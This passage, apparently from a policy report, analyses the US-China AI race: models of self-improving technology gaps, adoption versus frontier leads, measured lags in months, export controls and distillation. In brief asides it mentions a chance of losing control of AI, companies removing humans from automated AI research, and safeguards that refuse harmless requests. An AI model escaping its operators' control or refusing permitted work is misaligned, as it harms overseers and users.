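The input that matters most is *a*, the self-feedback of technology, which diffusion lowers and the self-improvement loop raises. If *a* is 0.1 and nothing else acts on the gap, the gap doubles in about 7 years. A leader whose technology is 1.5 times as good would then be 2.25 times as good after 7 years and about 5 times as good after 14. If *a* is −0.25, the gap halves in less than 3 years, and the same leader's technology would by then be only 1.22 times as good.

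### When the gap closes and when it grows

If *a* is positive, the gap always grows, whatever values the other inputs take within their ranges. If *a* is negative, the gap can still grow through a loop that Sytsma calls the development flywheel. Wider use of AI produces experience and data that improve the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. With enough hardware, this loop wins if

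*b* × *c* > |*a*| × *d*,

where |*a*| is the size of *a* without its minus sign. The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is how fast the two gaps close by themselves. If both close at 0.2 a year, the right side is 0.04. With *b* and *c* both at 0.1 the leader's advantage fades, and with both at 0.3 it grows.

When hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns more from it. The gap then grows if

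*b* × *m* > |*a*| × (*h* − *m*).

If |*a*| and *h* are both 0.2 and learning from use is strong (*b* = 0.9), *m* has to exceed about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale means spending about 3.6 percent of GDP a year on AI hardware. By comparison, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4 percent of world GDP. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead, because the richer country can spend more to end its own shortage.

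When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the output gap but does not stop a technology gap that is already growing.

### Results of the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain input uniformly from its range. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it pulled ahead for reasons outside the model. The two economies converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. The table shows how many runs reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

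| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Technology had positive self-feedback in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and these runs took about 10 years on average to reach it. Almost all the remaining runs reached the gap through the hardware spending loop, which took longer. Two reached it through the development flywheel alone.

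These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for *a*. That range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the draws are positive, and all of those runs diverge. These facts and the reported totals are enough to estimate how the 4,000 runs divide.

| Outcome | Positive self-feedback (about 2,500 runs) | Negative self-feedback (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
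| Gap closes | none | about 56% |
| Gap grows, but stays below a hundredfold for 20 years | about 22% | about 38% |
| Gap reaches a hundredfold within 20 years | about 78% | about 5% |

The model's predictions therefore depend heavily on whether one assumes that self-improvement will outpace diffusion. Even a growing gap may remain modest. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years.

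Sytsma's upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. AI software has improved by about 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms, which means it has doubled every six months. Sytsma assumes that automated AI research would make this four times as fast, adding 4.2. He also assumes that half the improvement matters for the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after the follower copies it, which gives a limit of about 0.5 (4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25). If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be 0.21, and the share of positive draws would fall from 62 to 41 percent.

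With a value of 0.50, a technological advantage of 1 percent would also by itself grow into a more than hundredfold advantage in a little over 12 years. In reality, a follower that far behind would have much more to copy, and Sytsma accepts that if catch-up were stronger at larger gaps, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

The evidence on the sign of *a* is poor. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes what it calls the "durable lead assumption" in arguments against regulation. It reports that on one measure the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Taken literally, that is about five times as fast as the fastest closing rate in Sytsma's range. But test scores bunch together near the top of a test and do not measure how much work a model can do. These scores also come from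 a period in which AI did little to speed up AI research.

For the argument about pacing, the effect of changing the head start's length may matter more than the overall percentages. Halving it from 12 months to 6 lowers the share of runs with a hundredfold gap by only 1 to 4 percentage points. These months measure how long the leader spends pulling ahead rather than the lead itself, so they don't translate directly into a delay. Still, in this model, whether the gap grows depends much more on who is ahead than on how far ahead they are. If China overtook the United States, the same loops would work in China's favour. A slowdown that shortened the American lead would therefore hurt the United States far less than one that reversed it.

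### Late attempts to stop the leader

Sytsma then tests whether two packages of measures by the follower can still work once the leader's income is five times its own. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies, which slows its research and its use of AI. *Ecosystem containment* restricts where the leader can sell and use its AI, for example through technical standards and procurement rules in other countries. The table shows how often each package prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have opened within 20 years.

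| Package | Positive self-feedback | Negative self-feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Where self-feedback was positive, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only about a year if it didn't prevent the gap entirely. Starting earlier helped, and strong denial then worked in about a quarter of cases. Sytsma concludes that waiting for proof of a decisive advantage may mean acting too late.

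Late action looks weak partly because of how much it is assumed to lower *a*. Strong denial lowers *a* by 0.06, so it can make self-feedback negative only where *a* was below 0.06, which is about an eighth of the positive range. Nobody knows whether real restrictions would lower *a* by 0.06 or 0.3, and a reduction of 0.3 would remove the self-feedback in most of these runs. The high success rates in the last column also come from only about 80 runs.

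In these simulations the follower restricts the leader, whereas with American export controls on chips the leader restricts the follower. The model suggests that controls like these would do most to preserve a lead if they made *a* positive by blocking diffusion. Davidson also considers blocking diffusion the decisive and difficult step.

### Control, war and Chinese growth

All of Sytsma's runs assume that AI systems reliably do what their operators want, and none includes misuse or loss of control. They therefore estimate the value of winning only if the winner's AI is safe, and can't show whether a country should accept more risk in order to win. If rushing gave the leader a 20 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the leader would have at most an 80 percent chance of benefiting from any dominance the model predicts.

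The assumption that AI can do every job also makes divergence more likely. In an appendix, Sytsma treats AI and people as imperfect substitutes and finds that extra AI adds less to output as long as human work still matters, so a lead in AI produces a smaller lead in income. This matches the weak-links economy that Jones describes, and these conditions could last through the years in which today's months-long lead could be kept or lost.

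Neither Davidson nor Sytsma models a military response. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one from getting far ahead, and Sytsma leaves open whether an economic advantage would bring military or political dominance. A much poorer country can sometimes deter a richer one. The American economy is many times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons still limit what the United States can force it to do. A trailing country that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to act before the gap became too large.

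The follower may also have advantages. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies. In the simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead as long as AI only helps people work. Once AI produces things independently, output depends more on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are. China then narrows the gap and under some conditions overtakes the United States. This result depends on the assumption that China's agents multiply and improve quickly, much as Sytsma's result depends on the range of *a*.

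If both governments believe that whichever country builds AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they have a reason to race even if they are wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* that an all-out race driven by this belief would pose serious national security risks for the United States.

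## Inventing AI first or using it most widely

A country can lead in building AI and still gain less from it than a rival that uses it more. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that having the most advanced version of a technology like AI usually does not decide which country comes out ahead, contrary to the slogan "whoever wins AI wins".

### Ding's case for adoption

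General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, can change nearly every industry. In a South China Morning Post interview, partly reprinted in *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding argues that they make countries powerful by raising productivity throughout the economy, and that sustained growth then supports military and geopolitical influence. He calls the spread of a technology through an economy "diffusion", but "adoption" is clearer because "diffusion" can also mean the passage of know-how from one country to another.

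Ding's historical example is electricity. By his account, the Soviet Union was a leading innovator, but by 1970 the United States had spread the technology most widely. Even in the United States, the boost to productivity came four decades after the first electric dynamo, because engineers still had to develop complementary inventions such as the steam turbine.

On this view, a country's success depends on how well it can spread breakthroughs from its best laboratories to small and medium-sized businesses in places like Iowa or Qinghai, an inland Chinese province. Ding considers human capital the most important factor. The owner of a small factory can buy access to an excellent AI model in an afternoon, but somebody still has to connect it to the machines, notice when it is wrong and reorganise the work around it. A country needs many people with these ordinary skills, and colleges and employers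 that train them. Research spending, highly cited papers and the number of top AI start-ups are poor measures of a country's ability to spread AI in this way.

The electricity case shows that invention without adoption is not enough, but it supports only part of the thesis. The United States had the world's largest economy long before 1970, and rich countries buy more electricity, so its wide use of electricity was partly a result of its wealth.

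In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, Ding applies the argument to AI and concludes that the United States is preparing for the wrong kind of competition. He expects it to last decades with no obvious end, whereas national security officials picture a race to AGI that ends within a few years and leaves the winner permanently ahead.

### When the invention can do research

Unlike the dynamo, AI may be able to design better versions of itself. In Sytsma's model, this feedback is the main way a lead becomes entrenched. The adoption that matters most for this feedback happens inside AI companies. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that the first company to automate AI research stands to gain a decisive advantage, which gives every company a strong incentive to take humans out of the process.

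Very capable AI might also weaken Ding's mechanism directly. If AI agents could install themselves in the Iowa factory, retrain the staff and check the results, a shortage of skilled people would no longer slow adoption. The country with the best AI might then adopt it fastest, provided it could run enough agents.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) replies that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The AGI would have to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and a government would have to turn the AGI's capabilities into wealth and influence, which it might fail to do. This is convincing as an argument about income because it fits the weak-links economy, where the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from those it can.

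Ding's argument is less convincing about military power. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes how Mythos, a model from Anthropic, found software vulnerabilities that the best human experts had missed. A government could exploit such a model even if no factory or hospital adopted it. Ding (2023) accepted this limit in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, saying that his argument had less bearing on the other ways AI could affect national security. His thesis therefore weakens the claim that the frontier leader will grow richest, but does little to weaken the claim that the leader will win wars.

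### Two national strategies

JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on developing the most advanced AI and China as betting on deploying it. Spending and investment are consistent with this description. American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and Chinese companies $98 billion, and the United States attracted 75 percent of the world's venture capital for AI, compared with 5 percent for China.

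The stated aims overlap more. China's 2017 AI plan, as the bank summarises it, set targets of catching up with the leading countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs by 2025 and becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is a frontier goal. The current Five-Year Plan puts more weight on use, calling for "AI+", the integration of AI into industry, science and government, along with self-reliance in chips and "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. Chan (2026) describes a "full-stack" approach, from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications.

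The US government also has a stated policy on adoption. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 puts frontier innovation, energy and supply chains first, but Ding credits it with identifying slow adoption as the key bottleneck. He thinks the administration's other policies have harmed adoption far more than the plan has helped it.

Open models are the most distinctive part of the Chinese approach. Developers can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, often cheaply. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that this makes AI affordable for factories, logistics networks and robotics. JPMorganChase argues that a model 90 percent as capable as the best, but far cheaper, will be chosen for most practical uses. If such a model also delivers 90 percent of the benefit per use, a country relying on it benefits more than a rival using the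 best model once it uses AI about 11 percent more (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11).

Open models earn their developers little money, and some Chinese companies have begun to restrict access to their newer ones. Foreign companies also benefit from these models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. America's success in adopting AI therefore includes the use of Chinese models.

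Chinese industrial policy has a similar effect on prices. The state tends to subsidise whole sectors, and the companies in them compete fiercely. Total profits in electric vehicles fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024. Low prices speed up adoption, but they leave companies with less money to develop the next generation of technology.

### Who uses AI more

The claim that America invents while China adopts is hard to confirm. CSIS compares three sources and finds that they contradict one another.

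| Source and date | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations "using GenAI" | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who use AI at work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Chinese adoption was rising fast during the sixteen months in which these figures fall from 83 to 15 percent. The figures fall because the sources count different things. In the first row, an organisation where three people use a chatbot counts as a user, as does one that has rebuilt its production around AI. In that same survey, American organisations were slightly ahead of Chinese ones in having "fully implemented" the technology. McKinsey's regions are larger than the two countries, and its totals are nearly equal even though respondents use AI differently.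 In Greater China 25 percent used AI regularly for work and another 31 percent for both work and personal purposes, while in North America the shares were 15 and 42 percent.

Microsoft's figures imply that a larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China, but that China has more users in total, about 150 million compared with 58 million. The share of people who use AI is the better guide to incomes, but the total may matter more for national power or for the amount of data users generate.

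China has a clearer advantage in factories. It had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024, against 393,700 in the United States. China also has many more factory workers, so the gap per worker is smaller, and most industrial robots repeat fixed movements without advanced AI. Still, China's experience with automation should help when better AI for robots arrives. The United States has an advantage in cloud computing. Chinese companies use the cloud relatively little, which makes it harder for them to introduce and upgrade AI systems on a large scale.

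CSIS concludes that it is unclear whether China has an advantage in adopting AI. None of these sources measures how much AI raises output where people use it, and the newest is a year old. They give no good reason to think that the United States has given up wider adoption to lead in developing frontier AI, and it may be ahead in both, at least per person.

### What a slower frontier would cost

Acemoglu's formula, which multiplies the share of tasks by the saving on each, can separate the two cases. Suppose firms now use AI for 20 percent of suitable tasks and save 15 percent on each, for a total saving of 3 percent. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways the next two years could go.

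| Next two years | Tasks using AI | Saving per task | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier advances and adoption doubles | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Frontier stands still but adoption doubles anyway | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Frontier and adoption both stand still | 20% | 15% | 3% |

A two-year halt at the frontier would reduce firms' gain from 5 percentage points to 3 if they are still learning to use the models they have, and to zero if they are waiting for better ones. In either case, pacing would reduce the gain by less than a halt would. The popularity of cheap, "good enough" models suggests that much adoption does not depend on the frontier, but tasks that today's AI cannot do reliably will have to wait for better models.

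Slowing frontier AI development would also have a short-term economic cost, mainly through lower investment rather than lower productivity. CSIS reports that American GDP grew by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025, excluding information-processing equipment and software, a category that includes data centres. A sudden fall in AI investment would hurt the economy, but less than this figure suggests, because America imports much of the equipment and investors would have spent some of the money elsewhere.

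Ding's thesis implies that the frontier lead is less valuable, so a country would lose less if pacing ended its lead. But if AI spreads slowly and needs people at every step, as electricity did, a runaway self-improvement loop is also less likely, and pacing prevents less harm. If AI soon automates research, both the frontier lead and caution are worth more. Ding's thesis therefore implies both a smaller loss and a smaller benefit from pacing, but it does not show which is larger.

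### Whether safety helps adoption

Reliability matters most for AI agents, because their errors can accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task without error only 37 percent of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time does so 90 percent of the time. A company might trust the second agent to pay its suppliers but not the first, so work that makes AI behave as intended can open up uses that greater capability alone would not.

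*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) extends the argument to whole countries. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. Jackson therefore treats the value of AI to a country as its benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He describes countries as competing in five related races, including developing AGI and adopting AI throughout the economy, and argues that managing risk well can be an advantage.

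JPMorganChase makes a similar case for controlled access to models. Open models spread faster at first, but users who doubt a model's security, or don't know who is liable when it fails, may stop adopting it. The bank suggests that "slow and steady" could win. The argument is plausible, but neither the bank nor Jackson measures the effect. In the example above, greater reliability would have to raise AI use from 40 to 53 percent of suitable tasks to make up for a lack of progress at the frontier.

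The limited evidence on public trust is mixed. In surveys, Americans are less enthusiastic about AI than people in other countries, but according to Microsoft's figures they use it much more than people in China do. Distrust may affect adoption more through politics than through individual use. Seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their area, and this opposition could limit the computing capacity that adoption needs. In China, two rulings have held that employers may not dismiss workers because of AI. Such a rule makes adoption less profitable for each employer, but it could also prevent a backlash that would slow adoption overall.

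Safety measures also differ in how much they benefit the customer. Testing that catches an agent's mistakes helps the company that uses the agent, so that company has a reason to pay for it. Safeguards that stop a model from helping someone build a weapon protect people who are not customers. These safeguards may not increase sales, and can reduce them if the model also refuses harmless requests.

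## How far the United States is ahead, and what export controls add

The third premise of the argument against slowing down is that the US lead is small enough that the country could lose it. Most analysts who measured the lead in 2026 put it at four to eight months. Part of it comes from US export controls on advanced chips, which many people in Washington want to tighten.

### Two ways to count the months

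There are two ways to measure a lead in months. The usual one, the backward-looking gap, is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides advance at the same speed. Suppose the leader gains 16 points a year on some index, the follower gains 12, and the follower is 8 points behind. The backward-looking gap is six months (8/16 of a year), and the forward-looking gap is eight months (8/12 of a year).

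The forward-looking gap is a forecast, whereas the backward-looking gap is measured. A government that fears a particular capability should care more about the forward-looking gap, because that is how long it has to prepare before the other country has the capability too.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated in two ways how far Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, trailed US models. Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, between two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. Trend lines through all the frontier models gave a lag of 6.1 months. The 90 percent range for the score, 153.9 to 158.2, spans more than three months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace, so a single model's score is too imprecise to distinguish a four-month lead from a six-month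 one.

scaling01 estimated the forward-looking gap by projecting when a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026 with an estimated score of 161. The trend for Chinese models as a group reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out, and the trends for the two fastest Chinese companies reach it about 9 months after.

### Readings since 2023

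The research organisation Epoch AI has the longest data series on the US lead. Every frontier model on its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Most newer estimates are close to that average. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap for Chinese open-weight models had narrowed from the six to ten months it had been for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses a longer lag. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* give the most recent figures.

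| Source | Time of reading | What it compares | China behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best models on Epoch's index | 7 months on average |
| AI Security Institute, as NDTV reports | July 2026 | Open-weight Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Fist and colleagues | August 2026 | Historical trends | about 8 months |
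| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI, as Tom's Hardware reports | Late 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Tom's Hardware says the gap has probably widened since the last comparison and could reach nine months. David Sacks, who has argued that the United States must not slow down, has put the lead at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours. The two sides of the pacing debate therefore largely agree on its size. Sacks concludes that "every month counts", while 80,000 Hours argues that the United States may have room to slow down because China depends on American help.

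### What scores and release dates hide

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent, but a percentage gap does not correspond to a fixed number of months. Kimi K3 scored only 3.4 percent less than Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, yet scaling01 expected Chinese companies to match Mythos Preview 9 to 11 months after its release.

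Tests with right and wrong answers can also squeeze a large difference in ability into a small difference in scores. Epoch's index allows for this with a statistical method called item response theory, which in its simplest form assumes that

share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the capability needed to score 50 percent, and *s* is how sharply scores respond to capability. A gap of 8 points between two models is nearly seven months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. With an invented value of 0.15 for *s*, two such models score 50 and 77 percent on a test where *D* equals the weaker model's capability. On a test 20 points easier, they score 95 and 98.5 percent.

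A company can also choose tests that suit its model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 tests, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none covered cybersecurity or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. On an index by Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming tasks, Kimi K3 was only about 1.5 months behind.

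Release dates can make the lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before anyone outside did. ChinaTalk argues that American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies rush to release theirs, so it adds two months to the American lead. The extra months matter for the self-improvement loop, because companies can use unreleased models in their own research, but much less for adoption, because customers can't use those models yet.

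Comparisons of open-weight models may err in the other direction, because the best Chinese model may be a closed one.

### How many months compute is worth

Compute explains the US lead better than talent or energy. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many of them work in America, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. China also produces more energy than the United States, but TIME expects this advantage to matter only if China gets more chips.

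Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary because they measure different things. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the national ratio at 10 to 1. According to an IFP estimate reported by ChinaTalk, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.

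From the past relationship between compute and capability, IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so the advantage is four doublings, and

13 months ÷ 4 doublings = 3.25 months per doubling.

The lead from compute is 3.25 months for each doubling of the compute ratio. Astral Codex Ten gives a higher estimate, equating a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling.

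| Compute ratio | Doublings | Lead by IFP's conversion | Lead by Astral Codex Ten's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 2.3 | 7.5 months | 8 to 17 months |
| 10 to 1 | 3.3 | 11 months | 12 to 24 months |
| 16 to 1 | 4 | 13 months | 14 to 29 months |
| 32 to 1 | 5 | 16 months | 18 to 36 months |

A compute ratio can be converted into a time lag because the frontier keeps advancing. A follower with half the leader's resources is roughly where the leader was one doubling ago. IFP's figure implies that effective compute at the frontier, meaning compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows about 13-fold a year. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, compute itself must grow a little more than fourfold a year. The faster the frontier advances, the fewer months each doubling represents.

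The conversion also assumes that Chinese companies use their compute about as well as American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a shortage of compute is unlikely to make them more inventive. Finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which need compute, and companies with plenty of compute can usually also pay for the best researchers.

### What distillation wins back

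Judging by compute alone, the United States should be 13 months ahead, about twice the lead measured in tests. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which it equates to Chinese companies having four times their actual compute.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* reaches a similar conclusion about companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute. Its guess is that distillation makes the gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. Hindustan Times quotes an estimate by Saif Khan that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan co-wrote IFP's August report, so his estimate may not be independent of IFP's.

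There is little evidence on how much distillation helps. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. But DeepSeek had full access to the stronger model, which a company copying a rival does not. The benefit also varies greatly with the test. On one test, Epoch found that distillation saved several times the compute for early training, and on another it saved hundreds of times as much or more. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The companies clearly wanted the data, but the report doesn't show how much it helped them.

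Others think distillation matters less. Several leading Chinese companies deny that it explains their progress. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that distilled models may do well on particular tests but worse elsewhere, and that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires a company to do its own large-scale training by trial and error. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese companies lead the world in research on making models more efficient, but mostly use their innovations to build versions of American products.

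IFP's estimate that the US compute advantage is worth 13 months is also hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's correction for unreleased models. If the real lead is nearly nine months, Chinese companies can have made up only about four months by all means combined. But ChinaTalk thinks that distillation, theft, cheaper data and published ideas together are worth more than 6.5 months to them. On those figures, the US would lead by more than 15 months without these shortcuts, which is more than IFP's conversion of compute into months can explain.

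New defences against distillation may help to show how much it reduces the US lead over China. Anthropic believes that its measures have cut the amount of data copied by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects people to find ways around them. If distillation shortens the lead by 6.5 months and the defences hold, the lead should grow markedly during 2027. But the United States restricted Chinese access to chips at about the same time as the defences were introduced, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

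### What the controls add to the lead

In 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls impose costs that have slowed China substantially, though they are not absolute barriers. It also finds that officials often took months to close known gaps in the controls.

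For years the largest gap in US export controls was that Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains that American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. It cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

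In late 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on how data centres provide compute to Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Data centres in the region then had spare capacity, and Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

Export controls explain only part of the compute gap. Chinese companies also have less money, which Chan names alongside the controls as a constraint on Chinese laboratories. Spending figures give a rough estimate of how much the controls add. According to JPMorganChase, the United States spent five times as much on AI as China in 2025. If Chinese companies could buy chips freely and compute were proportional to spending, the compute ratio would be 5 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. By IFP's conversion, this would shrink the American lead from compute from 13 months to 7.5, so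 the controls add about 5.5 months. If Chinese companies win back half of any lead through distillation, the controls add a little under three months to the lead that tests can measure.

This result depends heavily on the spending ratio. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, in which case the controls add more. If the two countries spent equally, the controls would account for all 13 months.

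RAND adds that controls affect a single training run less than a whole industry. A company short of chips can still concentrate them on one impressive model, but it then has fewer for experiments and customers. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that DeepSeek's low prices mean little while it lacks the compute to serve many customers. The controls may therefore slow Chinese adoption more than a comparison of the best models suggests.

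### Lost sales, Chinese chips and leaks

The most visible cost of the controls is lost sales. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling there. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned President Trump that the company would lose $5.5 billion. By July Nvidia expected to receive the licences. The $5.5 billion is about 1 percent of what American companies spent on AI that year. The American economy loses even less if Nvidia can use the same production capacity to make chips for other customers.

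Huang argues more broadly that America needs to keep exporting chips to stay ahead in AI. He has a commercial interest in this, but the argument has some economic merit. A ban on the best foreign chips protects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, much as a high tariff would, because it gives Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. According to Huang, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 90 percent before the controls to 50 percent by May 2025. DeepSeek is now adapting its software to Huawei's chips. If Huawei uses the protected market to become competitive, the United States could eventually lose both chip sales to China and its leverage over the country.

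Huawei is still a long way from that. Fewer than half of the chips its manufacturer produced worked, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. If a batch costs the same at both, each working Chinese chip costs at least 1.8 times as much to make. The best Western chip was about three times as powerful as the best Chinese one in 2025, down from about ten times in 2018. But David Feith of the Hudson Institute puts Nvidia's advantage at five to eight times and thinks it could reach 17 times by 2027. He cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

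Anthropic also points out that China launched its main chipmaking subsidies years before the controls. China would therefore have tried to build its own chips anyway, but the controls have given private Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips.

Smuggling and other evasion reduce the benefit of the controls. Blablová and Rahman think smugglers probably brought tens of thousands of high-performance chips into China in 2024, compared with about a million weaker Nvidia chips that arrived legally. They also cite an estimate that TSMC unknowingly made more than 2 million chip components for Huawei through shell companies. In 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

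By this conversion, smuggling that adds 10 percent to Chinese compute shortens the US lead from compute by about two weeks, while foreign rentals that double Chinese compute shorten it by more than three months. If rentals supply more compute than smuggling, the late-2026 rules on rented compute may preserve more of the lead than catching smugglers would.

Whether the benefits of export controls outweigh their costs depends on how long the competition lasts. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and is less sure about the period after that. If the decisive period is short, as national security officials tend to assume, Huawei has little time to benefit from protection. If the competition lasts decades, as Ding expects, the incentive for China to build its own chips matters far more.

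### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening the controls and stopping distillation. The lower end is within reach by IFP's conversion, since today's 16-fold advantage would be worth 13 months without distillation. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170 to 1, more than ten times the current one. Astral Codex Ten's conversion is more favourable, and at its upper end a 10-to-1 advantage would be enough for 24 months. Anthropic cites a study that projects an advantage of about 11 to 1 under stronger controls, which would be worth 11 months by IFP's conversion.

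Another reason Anthropic expects a longer lead is that companies with more compute can run more experiments and more AI systems that do research. An advantage in chips may therefore grow into an advantage in algorithms. Epoch agrees that this self-improvement loop, which Amodei wants to slow, could widen the gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

Anthropic would profit from the policy it recommends. It competes with cheap Chinese models, and it or its suppliers could buy the chips that don't go to China. However, it has adopted defences against distillation that may reduce its revenue by 5 to 7 percent, according to Hindustan Times. Its commercial interest is a good reason to prefer estimates from people who don't sell AI models, though it doesn't make the claim wrong.

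A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) describes the American campaign against distillation as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and the competitive order around it, aligned with American interests. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating speed, because nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic does name a range, but it does not commit to slowing down once America reaches it.

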